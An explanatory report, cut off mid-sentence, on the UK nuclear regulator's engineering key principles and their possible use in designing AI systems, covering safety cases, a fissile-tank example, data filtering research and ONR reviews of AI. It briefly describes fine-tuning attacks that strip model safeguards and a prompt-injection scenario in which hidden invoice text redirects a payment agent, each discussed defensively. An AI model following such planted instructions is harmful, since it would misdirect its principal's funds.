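# The UK nuclear regulator's engineering key principles as a template for AI design

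## The five principles and how the nuclear regulator uses them

The engineering key principles are five short statements that British nuclear inspectors use to judge the design of reactors, fuel factories, waste stores and other nuclear plants. Labelled EKP.1 to EKP.5, they cover inherent safety, fault tolerance, defence in depth, safety functions and safety measures. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's independent regulator of nuclear safety and security, publishes them at the start of the long engineering chapter in its Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs). They deal only with radiological hazards. Engineers have applied them to AI components in nuclear plants, and people disagree about whether they, or similar ideas, could guide the design of AI systems outside nuclear power. Much of that disagreement depends on details of the principles' wording that are not apparent from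 their titles.

### Safety cases and ALARP

With a few exceptions, nobody may install or operate a nuclear installation in Great Britain without a site licence from ONR. ONR attaches 36 standard conditions to every licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), a barristers' briefing. One of them requires the licensee to produce a safety case.

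A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a plant is safe enough for its intended use. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim might be that cooling water will keep flowing if a pump fails. The argument would be that a second pump runs on a separate power supply, and the evidence would include the test records for both. The licensee writes the case and is responsible for it. Inspectors read only a sample, and they look more closely where the hazard is greater or where they have less confidence in the company. ONR also tells licensees not to use a safety case to justify a decision they have already made, and it points out that producing the document does not make the plant safe. The concern persists. In ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*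 (2026), the regulator's deputy director Colin Tait talks of restoring safety cases to their original purpose as a practical tool for managing risk.

The case has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, the everyday name for a duty in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulated nuclear sites before ONR did, explained the test in *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Plants* (1992). The operator must keep adding precautions until the cost of the next one, "whether in money, time or trouble, is grossly disproportionate" to the risk it would avert. Suppose a second shut-off valve costs £1 million and the harm it can be expected to avert is worth £800,000. Under ALARP the operator should probably fit the valve, even though an ordinary cost-benefit calculation would reject it, because a cost one quarter above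 the benefit is hardly a gross disproportion. HSE offered no general multiplier for gross disproportion and thought that none would be appropriate.

In practice, an ALARP argument starts with whether the designer has followed good practice, meaning what competent engineers do for plants of this kind. Numerical risk levels then serve as a check. For a person living just outside a site, the 2014 edition uses a risk of death from accidents of 1 in 10,000 a year as the basic safety level and 1 in a million a year as the objective. Even when the risk meets either figure, the law requires the operator to take any further precaution that is cheap enough. This test is loose, and *Ways of Working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a government text from 2026, records complaints from industry that it is hard to tell when "enough evidence is enough" and that the doubt can lead to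 disproportionately cautious decisions.

The SAPs are guidance on how to judge all this, and most of them are not law. ONR wrote nearly every principle with "should" and kept "must" for a small group of fundamental principles at the front, which reflect legal duties. An inspector picks the principles that matter for the plant and gives more weight to the overall balance of safety than to satisfying each one. A licensee may take a different route if it can show an equivalent outcome.

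ONR also says that the SAPs are not sufficient on their own as design or operational standards. The previous edition, HSE's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2006), tied that caveat to the "non-prescriptive nature" of British nuclear regulation. The caveat matters to anyone who wants a template, because nuclear inspectors use the five principles to question other people's designs, with the help of codes, standards and technical guides that run to far more pages. The principles do not specify details such as the thickness of a wall.

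### The editions

HSE's inspectors published their first set of principles, for power reactors, in 1979 and a companion set for nuclear chemical plants in 1983. Amendments followed in 1988 after the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. The 1992 edition merged the two sets and numbered the principles P1, P2 and so on. Its engineering chapter already had a group of "key principles". To explain how engineering judgement relates to calculated risk, the edition compared the whole set to a yardstick, with the engineering principles as the stick and the numerical targets as the marks on it.

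The labels EKP.1 to EKP.5 were in place by 2006. ONR next fully revised the SAPs in 2014, after the Fukushima accident, and kept the 2006 labels for continuity. The UK's Chief Nuclear Inspector had reported in 2011 that the accident exposed no significant gaps in the principles, but recommended a review to make sure the SAPs reflected its lessons. A January 2020 revision corrected typographical errors and updated references to legislation, so "the 2014 SAPs" and "the 2020 SAPs" are the same document for most purposes.

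### A narrow tank and five principles

A tank in a fuel reprocessing plant can illustrate all five principles. The tank holds a solution of fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. When a nucleus splits, it releases neutrons. If on average at least one of them splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself. An accidental reaction of this kind is called a criticality incident, and it can give people nearby a dangerous dose of radiation.

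Neutrons that escape through the surface of the liquid can't split atoms in it, so whether a chain reaction starts depends partly on the shape of the tank. An upright cylinder of radius r and height h has a surface-to-volume ratio of 2/r + 2/h. Adding liquid increases h, but the ratio never falls below 2/r. If the cylinder is narrow enough for the most reactive solution the plant can produce, the operators can fill it to any height without starting a chain reaction. The same liquid might go critical in a wide, round tank.

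**EKP.1, inherent safety.** The 2014 edition makes an inherently safe design the "underpinning safety aim", so far as the purpose of the plant allows. Such a design avoids the hazard instead of controlling it, or arranges things so that a particular harm cannot happen. ONR's own example is a "criticality safe vessel", which is our tank. It lists three ways to approach the aim:

- hold no more of the harmful substance than the job requires;
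- control its physical state, so as to remove or reduce what it can do;
- keep the energy in the process as low as the job permits.

For the tank, that could mean storing less solution, preventing solids from settling out of it, and running the process at low temperature and pressure. The clause about purpose limits which hazards designers can remove. They can't remove the chain reaction from a power reactor, for example, because the reactor needs it to work.

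ONR distinguishes inherent safety from passive safety, which is protection that works without power, moving parts or an operator. Inherent safety is the higher standard because it requires a demonstration that the harm is physically impossible. In paragraph 145 ONR uses a criticality-safe vessel to illustrate inherent safety, but in paragraph 571, on criticality, it calls geometry the principal means of *passive* control. The two passages are consistent if the label depends on what the owner can demonstrate. Water around a tank reflects neutrons back into it. If the owner can show that the tank stays safe even when the room floods, the wall is dented or the wrong solution is sent in, the design is inherently safe against criticality. If the demonstration depends on the room staying dry, the tank's shape is a passive measure, though still a good one. In both cases the shape protects only against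 criticality, and the liquid is still radioactive and can still leak.

Under **EKP.2 (fault tolerance)**, designers should minimise the plant's sensitivity to faults. Any failure, process upset or mistaken operation should move the plant towards a safer condition or produce no significant response. Where neither is possible, ONR asks for "long time constants", so that important quantities drift only slowly from their intended values.

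A time constant measures how quickly a system responds to a disturbance, and a long one gives people more time to act. For example, a pool might hold 1,000 tonnes of water and spent fuel that gives off one megawatt of heat. If the cooling fails, the water warms by a little under 1°C an hour, ignoring heat losses, and takes about three days to go from 40°C to boiling. With 100 tonnes of water, it would take about seven hours.

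Overfilling the narrow tank causes no chain reaction, which is the kind of outcome EKP.2 favours. A leak is more dangerous because the liquid leaves its safe shape and could collect in a deep sump. A broad, shallow tray under the tank would catch it as a thin sheet, from which neutrons escape easily. A slow feed pump would also help by giving staff time to notice a wrong concentration.

**EKP.3, defence in depth.** A design should have several independent barriers to the progress of a fault, so that if one fails, the next makes up for it. ONR takes its five levels from the International Atomic Energy Agency. The third column below applies them to the tank as an example. "Design basis" means the range of faults the designers explicitly planned for.

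| Level | Aim and usual means | On the tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures, through conservative design, good construction and safety margins | A narrow cylinder with a margin on its diameter |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation, through control systems, alarms and procedures | Gauges and alarms for concentration and level |
| 3 | Control faults within the design basis so that they do not become accidents, through engineered safety features and multiple barriers | A shallow tray fitted with neutron absorbers |
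| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond the design basis and limit their consequences, through extra equipment and accident management | A radiation detector that triggers an injection of boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release, through emergency response on and off the site | Evacuation and emergency services |

This principle depends on the barriers being "independent", which ONR qualifies with "as far as practicable". If two barriers each fail once in 1,000 demands and nothing links them, both will fail together once in a million demands. But if a flood knocks out both once in 10,000 demands, the pair fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One remedy is diversity, which means using barriers that work in different ways. Criticality specialists use a similar rule, the double contingency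 approach, which requires the safety case to show that no accidental chain reaction can occur without at least two unlikely, independent changes at the same time.

**EKP.4** covers safety functions, which are the things that must be achieved for the plant to be safe, whatever equipment achieves them. ONR wants licensees to identify these functions through a structured analysis of normal operation and of every significant fault sequence, including those that begin with a fire, flood or earthquake. For the tank, the functions would include preventing criticality, confining the liquid and shielding the workers. The analysis is also how a licensee would discover that water from a fire hose might affect the tank's safety.

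**EKP.5, safety measures.** The licensee then identifies the equipment or procedures that will deliver each function. Their reliability should match the size of the hazard. Further principles grade functions from Category A (a principal role in nuclear safety) to Category C, and grade equipment from Class 1 to Class 3 to match. The class determines how demanding the standards for design, manufacture and testing must be. ONR includes instrumentation and control software in this grading.

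### Where the ranking lies

The numbers 1 to 5 are labels, not an order of preference. However inherently safe its design, a plant still needs defence in depth, an analysis of its safety functions and measures to deliver them. Designers apply EKP.4 before EKP.5, but only because they must identify a safety function before they can choose a measure to deliver it.

ONR states its actual preferences in the paragraphs beneath the principles. In paragraph 145, fault tolerance is the fallback: where a designer cannot achieve an inherently safe design, the design should be fault tolerant. The ranked list is in paragraph 155, under EKP.5. Safety should come from measures as near as possible to the top:

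- (a) passive measures, which rely on no control system, active safety system or human intervention;
- (b) active engineered measures that start automatically;
- (c) active engineered measures that somebody has to bring into service by hand;
- (d) administrative measures, such as operating rules;
- (e) mitigation, such as filtering or scrubbing.

The tank's narrow shape belongs at (a). A valve that shuts off the feed when a sensor reads too high a concentration belongs at (b), and a boron injection that an operator starts by pressing a button belongs at (c). A rule that staff must sample each batch before pumping it belongs at (d). Ventilation filters, which have no effect on a chain reaction but catch some of what escapes, belong at (e).

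ONR notes that choosing a measure high on the list does not rule out adding others lower down, so the designer of the tank should still want the valve and the sampling rule. Paragraph 156 applies a related preference to the levels of defence in depth. Barriers that prevent a fault or protect against it come first, and mitigation is no substitute for them. ONR's chapter on criticality refers a little loosely to "the hierarchy of controls" in the key principles, as if the whole group formed one hierarchy.

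### The 2026 draft

ONR (2025) announced a review of the SAPs in September 2025 and planned to publish the result in summer 2026. On 27 July 2026 it published a draft for consultation, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). ONR (2026) explains in the accompanying document that the draft is meant to bring the principles up to modern standards and cut the word count. Around the same time, the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) blamed risk aversion and excessive process for cost and delay. The draft splits up the five engineering key principles.

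| Subject | 2014 edition | 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent safety | EKP.1 | KP.5 |
| Fault tolerance | EKP.2 | KP.6 |
| Defence in depth | EKP.3 | KP.4 |
| Identifying safety functions | EKP.4 | ECS.1 |
| Identifying safety measures | EKP.5 | ECS.3 |
| Ranked list of measures | Paragraph 155, under EKP.5 | KP.7 |

The key principles no longer include safety functions and safety measures, which are now in a chapter called "Analysis informed design", along with the rules for grading them. Four other subjects complete the new group of eight. KP.1 is about demonstrating safety in proportion to the risk, KP.2 is about coordination with security and other requirements, and KP.8 is about the radioactive inventory. Under KP.3, the most demanding of the four, the licensee should show that any sequence leading to a large or early release of radioactivity is either physically impossible or, with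 a high degree of confidence, extremely unlikely.

The ranked list of measures is now a separate principle. It ends at administrative measures and no longer includes mitigation, which used to come last. Mitigation remains in the upper levels of defence in depth, which seems the better place for it, because "mitigation" describes when a measure acts, while "passive" and "active" describe how it works. The old list mixed the two. ONR now says that measures at any level of defence in depth may be passive, active or manual to varying extents, and explains that it ranks more passive measures higher because inspectors generally expect them to be more reliable. Passivity is now a matter of degree, ranging from a fixed radiation shield to a device that needs an active trigger and then works by itself.

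The text on inherent safety has changed less. It used to describe an inherently safe design as one that avoids hazards, and now describes it as one that "eliminates" them. It also adds chemical state to physical state as something to control, and no longer uses the criticality-safe vessel as its example. Fault tolerance is still the fallback, and the text still mentions "long time constants". KP.5 refers to KP.6 for passive safety, which is in KP.7, so the cross-reference looks like a mistake.

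The draft mentions AI as a tool for writing safety cases, not as part of a plant. If a licensee has used AI to generate part of a safety case, the case's owner should apply appropriate oversight and tell readers if AI substantially influenced the content. ONR also used AI, with human oversight, in drafting the new SAPs.

The consultation closed on 18 September 2026, and ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles consultation 2026* (2026) gives December as the target for the final version. ONR had not published it by 5 December. The wording and numbering could therefore still change, and ONR is open to a further revision afterwards for items that need more time. For now, engineers still cite the principles as EKP.1 to EKP.5. The draft's introduction keeps the old caveat that the SAPs are not sufficient on their own to serve as design or operational standards.

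## The case for designing AI systems by the five principles

No published work appears to apply ONR's five principles, EKP.1 to EKP.5, by number to the design of AI systems in general. A 2021 ONR review goes through the SAPs by name, but it concerns AI inside nuclear plants. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) matches a modular AI design to a different set of principles, which ONR wrote with the American and Canadian nuclear regulators. The case therefore draws on people who recommend nuclear safety as a model without discussing the five principles, and on proposals that resemble the principles but don't cite them.

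Joshua Clymer came closest to naming the SAPs as a template. In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues asked how a developer could argue that an advanced AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. They discuss arguments from "total inability", meaning that the system could not cause one even if it tried. EKP.1 applies much the same standard to a tank of fissile liquid. In an online discussion of the paper, Clymer cited the SAPs as a precedent for detailed guidance on assessing safety cases, and thought that nothing like them existed for advanced AI agents. The remark was brief, and Clymer did not discuss the engineering principles.

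Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, argued more broadly in 2023 that governments should regulate AI like nuclear energy, and that developers should have to show that a system is safe before they deploy it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a 2025 survey, describes similar proposals for "affirmative safety", under which developers must demonstrate that their activities keep certain risks below set thresholds. Such rules establish what developers have to prove, but not how to build a system that would pass. The engineering principles might help developers build one.

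### Why nuclear engineering

One argument comes from the history of nuclear reactors. According to *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025), early designers concentrated on getting energy out of fission at all, and their reactors had serious inherent weaknesses. Engineers added safety devices to control them. This generally worked until disasters such as Chernobyl showed that the devices could fail in exceptional circumstances. The industry then turned to reactors that were safe by design. The paper advises AI developers to make the same change without waiting for a comparable disaster.

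The comparison has some force because many AI safeguards are additions of this kind. A developer trains a language model on an enormous amount of text, including dangerous material, and then trains it to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with a copy of the model can reverse the second stage by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers could consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred training steps or fewer.

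A different argument starts from how little anyone knows about the odds. In a conventional risk calculation, an engineer lists every adverse event i, estimates its frequency f_i and its consequence c_i, and adds up the products:

R = Σ f_i c_i

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, think it impractical to list every event and estimate its frequency for systems built on language models, because nobody can list all the events and an attacker who adapts to the defences changes the frequencies. They recommend more than 100 strategies from engineers in other fields who have faced the same problem. These strategies need no probabilities and include safety margins, fail-safe states and layered defences. In an earlier trial on a system prone to false statements, 15% of the strategies were judged highly promising and new to the project, which had already considered or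 adopted another 31%.

British inspectors ask about the engineering before they look at the calculated risk, so most of the five principles still give a designer something to do when the risk cannot be usefully calculated. This seems the best reason to look at ONR's principles in particular. They also do not depend on one technology, since the same text already covers reactors and waste stores.

### ARIA's gatekeeper and Wong's divided agent

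The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into *Safeguarded AI*, a programme that promises numerical safety guarantees of the kind "we have come to expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation".

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original thesis, explains why testing can't supply such guarantees. Testing a model on a finite set of questions can reveal a problem, but if no answer is dangerous, testers have learned little about how the model would answer other questions. Dalrymple proposes a "gatekeeper" instead. Humans and AI systems together write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define harm within it. Another AI system searches for a proof that the probability of harm stays below a chosen limit when an AI controller runs the grid. A small, trusted program checks the proof. Developers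 also adapt the controller to make it easier to verify.

Dalrymple's method resembles EKP.4 because people have to define which outcomes to prevent before choosing the equipment. But it gives numbers a larger role than ONR does. A proof is only as good as its model of the world, so Dalrymple wants teams of humans to audit the models.

The programme has since shifted its focus to cybersecurity. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general-purpose AI had improved so quickly that there was little point in paying a team to develop specialised models. In the revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann moved the £18 million set aside for that work into verification tools and judged timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely. None of this shows that the gatekeeper would fail technically, but nobody has yet demonstrated it at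 the scale Dalrymple had in mind.

In 2023, Brendon Wong proposed "safety-first cognitive architectures", which divide an AI agent's work among separate, tightly restricted components. Wong observed that one model usually does most of an agent's planning, remembering and acting. In the proposed design, the component that plans might have no power to act, for instance, and the one that acts might have no lasting memory. The components would exchange human-readable messages at a controlled rate, and other models, ordinary software or humans would check the work at several points. The approach needs no proofs. Wong built on researcher Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, which similarly separates making a plan from choosing it and carrying it out.

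Wong's design has elements of EKP.1, because each part lacks abilities it does not need, and of EKP.3, because a bad plan has to get past several checks. Wong expected such systems to perform at least as well as less safe ones, but this was a judgement rather than a test result. The reasoning inside each language model also stays hidden, even if the messages between the models are readable.

### From principles to design choices

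The table pairs each principle with a choice an AI designer could make. The pairings are this report's own interpretations of ONR's wording, and neither ONR nor any of the people named above has endorsed them.

| Principle | Design choice for an AI system |
|---|---|
| EKP.1, inherent safety | Leave out a dangerous capability, either by keeping it out of the model or by withholding the access it would need |
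| EKP.2, fault tolerance | Take no action when something goes wrong, and limit how fast the system can act |
| EKP.3, defence in depth | Layer safeguards that fail for different reasons |
| EKP.4, safety functions | Use a hazard analysis to decide what must always hold, before choosing safeguards |
| EKP.5, safety measures | Prefer built-in limits to automatic blocks, automatic blocks to human intervention, and human intervention to written policy |

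Published work recommends most of the design choices. For EKP.2, Gutfraind and Bier suggest that software should go into a safe state, such as handing over to a human, when it detects an anomaly. The limit on speed is new, although Wong's control on the rate of messages is similar.

Defence in depth is the most familiar of the five principles in AI. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that OpenAI lists it as a core principle. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats nuclear power as a useful starting point but warns that some nuclear measures transfer badly. A plant can install a second pump in case the first wears out, but a second copy of a program doesn't protect against bugs because it has the same ones as the first.

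For EKP.4, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) recommends tracing how the failure of one component could lead to a hazard for the whole system. Gutfraind and Bier point to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the process industries that prompts analysts to think of what could go wrong.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) ranks AI safeguards in a way that closely resembles EKP.5. It starts from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to product safety, which ranks inherently safe design above protective devices, and protective devices above information for users, because devices can fail and people may not follow instructions. The paper similarly puts changes to the training data first, then changes to the model, then monitors and filters around it, and finally documentation and incident reporting. Such a ranking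 assumes that people can predict how effective each safeguard will be, and Ziosi and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet do this for AI.

### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read and pay suppliers' invoices. The agent might misread an amount, or a fraudster might send an invoice with hidden instructions to pay a different account. The figures in this example are hypothetical, and the analysis below follows the interpretations in the table.

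The designer would benefit from starting with **EKP.4**. A HAZOP applies guide words to a statement of what should happen, here "pay each genuine supplier the right amount, once, on time". "More" points to overpayments and double payments, "other than" to the wrong recipient, and "late" to wages that arrive after payday. The designer can then derive the safety functions: cap the total loss, pay only genuine suppliers, settle each debt once, and keep urgent payments moving. None of these mentions AI, and all would still apply if the company changed models.

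**EKP.1** suggests keeping the agent out of the company's main account and giving it a separate one that holds £20,000 and has no overdraft. A member of staff tops it up each working morning after checking the previous day's payments. Between top-ups the agent can't lose more than £20,000, whatever it does. This is the same idea as keeping no more fissile liquid than the job requires. As with the tank, the owner has to be able to demonstrate that the limit holds. If the account refilled automatically every day, a theft that began on a Friday could take £80,000 by Monday, from Friday's balance and three refills.

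Under **EKP.2**, an agent that can't read an invoice or loses a connection should withhold payment and ask staff. The designer also has to plan for retries, because the agent may pay twice if the bank makes a payment but its confirmation goes missing. A unique reference on each payment lets the bank ignore the repeat, so the fault has no significant effect. With a cap of £5,000 an hour, emptying the account takes four hours instead of a few seconds, and somebody may notice in that time. Withholding payment can also do harm, as when staff don't get their wages, so the agent should hand an unresolved payroll problem to a person well before payday.

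For **EKP.3**, the company could restrict payments to a list of suppliers that the agent cannot edit, alert staff to unusual amounts, and have a separate program block any payment that does not match a purchase order. Staff could cancel the agent's access to the bank in an emergency, and insurance might cover some of the remaining losses. The blocking program could be a short conventional program that compares the account number and the amount with the company's own records. It would never read the invoice, so the hidden text couldn't influence it. It should not be a second copy of the same language model reading the same invoice, because the hidden text might fool both copies.

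Under **EKP.5**, the small balance ranks first because it works even if nothing detects the fraud. The automatic check against purchase orders is next, followed by the power of staff to cut off access, then company policy. Insurance is last because it only offsets the loss. An instruction in the agent's prompt, such as "never pay a supplier you don't recognise", belongs low on the list. It works more like company policy than software, because the model may misread it or a fraudster may persuade the model to ignore it.

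Under this design, the agent can't pay a £50,000 invoice, so a person has to do it. For a business that mainly makes large purchases, the limit would defeat the agent's purpose, and the company would have to rely more on the measures further down. ONR accepts the same compromise with power reactors, which need a chain reaction to work.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

With the payment agent, EKP.1 meant withholding access. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, the equivalent is to remove the relevant texts from the training data. Several research groups tested this in 2025 and 2026.

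In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They trained some models on all the data and others on a filtered version. The simpler filter discarded any document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect words, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. On part of the data, the team used a more selective filter that passed the flagged documents to a small classifier for a further check. This filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training needed.

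The team measured knowledge related to biological threats with a public multiple-choice test. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they removed the questions a model could guess and added a version in which the model doesn't see the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no apparent loss of general knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Even harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid one of those added safeguards but did not affect the filtered models. In this respect filtering fits EKP.1, because a filtered model has no safeguard to switch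 off.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were removed, the equivalent figure was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because commercial models are far larger. Scores in biology, a neighbouring subject, fell slightly. The filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which answers the worry that a model has to understand a danger to decline it.

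Two other methods go further than filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the data and also interspersed training with steps that pushed the model away from medical knowledge. With a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the knowledge as after filtering alone. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes steering dangerous knowledge into a designated set of parameters so that developers can remove it. This method handles mislabelled documents better than filtering does, but it makes training less efficient.

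Some AI companies already filter their training data. OpenAI has said that it removed hazardous biosecurity material from the training data of an open-weight model, which anybody can download. Outsiders can't tell how well this worked. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* team, called the AI companies "incredibly secretive" about such work. Anthropic has published one figure, in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33%, relative to random guessing. For example, if the original model had scored 15 points above chance, the filtered one would have scored 10 points above chance.

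That falls far short of ONR's standard for inherent safety, which requires showing that the harm is impossible. Even the stronger results in *Deep Ignorance* do not meet it. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very much, and that anyone able to run 100 could probably run more. They expect the shortage of good training material to be the greater obstacle, since the dataset they used and its accompanying test cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering is probably closer to one of ONR's passive measures, because it works without a control system or an operator, but only under certain conditions.

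Filtering depends mainly on the model being unable to get the knowledge from elsewhere. When O'Brien and colleagues gave filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models used it and did well, so a model with a search engine could recover much of what the filter removed. A safeguard added after training resisted this attack, but no combination of defences the team tried held up when they also fine-tuned the model. They therefore recommend filtering as one layer of defence in depth.

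Filtering also suits only some hazards. It seems to work for precise scientific facts, which appear in a small share of documents, but to work much less well for general tendencies such as abusive language. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) raises the possibility that a model could piece together a dangerous capability from harmless data. It also leaves open whether filtering can limit skills, such as hacking, that are closely tied to useful ones. A developer who wants a model to help people find and fix security flaws can't filter out the knowledge of how attackers exploit them.

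## How nuclear engineers apply the principles to AI components

A nuclear operator that wants to use AI usually can't show that the model will never give a dangerous answer. Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data doesn't prevent ordinary mistakes, such as overlooking a flaw in a weld. Nuclear regulators, and the assurance engineers who advise them on whether systems are safe enough, therefore keep the existing principles but want safety to depend on the equipment and people around the AI rather than on the AI being right.

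In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) point out that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail, which makes it difficult to trust one with a safety function. They suggest relying instead on the wider architecture, with conventional equipment that limits the AI's inputs and outputs, and independent layers of protection that still work if the AI fails. They also favour the simplest technology that will do the job, which may not be AI.

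The regulators sort uses of AI by how much harm a failure could do and how independently the AI acts. An AI tool that helps engineers design a safety system could do a lot of harm, but the engineers have time to check its work. An AI that controls part of a reactor may act before anyone can check, so either it has to work properly or sturdier equipment has to make up for its failures.

Even an AI tool with no direct safety role can affect safety. In one of the regulators' examples, an AI recommends less maintenance on a turbine. The turbine then cuts out more often, the reactor shuts down in response, and its safety systems face more demands than they should. An operator who analysed only the AI's immediate task would miss this. The regulators present these points as considerations for developers and operators, not as requirements or guidance. One country's approval of a use would not bind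 the others.

### Where the SAPs come under strain

For *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), ONR had already commissioned the safety consultancy Adelard to search the SAPs for places where machine learning would cause trouble. In machine learning, a computer derives its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Adelard judged the principles themselves strong, but thought the guidance beneath them would need interpretation and some new reasoning. The clauses it singled out lie outside the five engineering key principles, and most require the operator to understand its systems or to demonstrate that they are reliable.

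Under FP.4, one of the fundamental principles, the operator must demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of its hazards. MS.2 calls for experts with a detailed understanding of the plant, and EHA.5 calls for an understanding of how the plant would respond to a hazard. An engineer can trace how conventional software gets from an input to an output, but usually can't do this for a neural network.

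The reviewers did not think that operators would normally need to. Safety cases already depend on specialised mathematics, such as the methods for estimating whether a component will fracture, that many of the people responsible do not understand in detail. The reviewers proposed three levels of understanding, and the operator would need a higher one as the AI became more autonomous or more important to safety:

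- At the first level, the operator knows how reliable the AI is in the intended use, how its makers measured this, and whether it goes on learning.
- At the second, the operator also knows what the training data covered. It would know, for example, that a robot had never trained in snow.
- At the third, the operator can follow individual decisions in detail, which the reviewers thought most commercial products of 2021 did not allow.

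Reliability is harder to deal with. ERL.1 and ERL.2 call for suitable analysis and data, and ESS.27 calls for comprehensive testing and appropriate software standards. The reviewers thought these demands were reasonable but could not say what evidence would meet them for machine learning.

A third difficulty is that designers should minimise the plant's dependence on human action under EHF.2, yet an obvious safeguard for an AI is a person who can overrule it. The reviewers suspected a hidden assumption that engineered systems are more trustworthy than people. EKP.5 seems to rest on the same assumption, since it ranks automatic measures above those that an operator starts by hand. That order may be wrong for a machine-learning system of unknown reliability.

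### The two-legged approach

Conventional software already has a milder version of the reliability problem, because a program can contain a fault that no test has triggered. ONR expects a "two-legged" case for software that matters to safety. For the first leg, production excellence, the developers show that they followed good practice from the first specification to the finished system, using accepted standards, quality management and tests of every function. If this leg has a weakness, they do extra work to compensate. For the second leg, independent confidence-building measures, people who did not produce the software examine the finished product, preferably with different methods, and review the design process and the tests.

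Machine learning makes both legs harder to build. The relevant standards are new, so following them is weaker evidence of safety. Nobody can test every function if part of the specification exists only as patterns in the training data. The second leg requires "complete" checking of the final software, and it is unclear what that would mean for a program that accepts any image a camera can produce.

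ONR's 2021 review also found that ONR had not made clear what each leg is supposed to prove. Each may show separately that the software is fit for purpose, or the first may do so while the second tests for weak points. Or the first may show only that the developers worked well, leaving the second to show that the software itself is good. Engineers can follow established practice for conventional software without settling this question, but for AI they have to find substitutes for some of the usual activities, and they can't judge a substitute without knowing what the original was meant to establish. The review recommended that ONR consider replacing the two legs with more specific claims, each with its own evidence.

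### Why testing is not enough

Robin Bloomfield, who co-wrote the 2021 review, and the computer scientist John Rushby argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in an AI. If they are right, an operator cannot avoid these difficulties just by testing the AI more.

Part of the problem is the number of tests required. If a system fails with probability p on each demand, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, an engineer needs enough tests without a failure to bring that probability down to 5%, or about 3/p tests. That means 29 tests for a failure rate of 1 in 10, about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000, and about three million for 1 in a million. If the developer retrains the model, the engineer probably has to start the count again.

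The tests also have to resemble what the system will meet in use. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a later study for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, notes that developers often split one collection of data into a training set and a test set, so any gaps in the training data are also in the test data. Testers of conventional software concentrate on boundary values because they can predict what happens in between, but AI models can have defects far from any boundary that a tester would think to try.

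Bloomfield and Rushby's alternative is "Assurance 2.0", a stricter way of writing safety cases that they proposed in 2020. As ONR's 2021 review describes it, authors spell out each step of their reasoning, search for "defeaters" (reasons why a conclusion might be false) and write counter-cases against their own position. Evidence must also help to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Suppose an AI that listens for leaking pipes correctly classifies 99% of a set of recordings, of which only 1% contain a leak. A detector that never reported a leak would score just as well, so the result provides almost no evidence that the AI can find leaks.

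The review also recommends a way to combine tests with earlier evidence, called conservative Bayesian inference. Suppose that before testing, engineers have confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε. They want to show that it is no higher than b, a less demanding figure. After n flawless tests, the lowest confidence consistent with their starting point is

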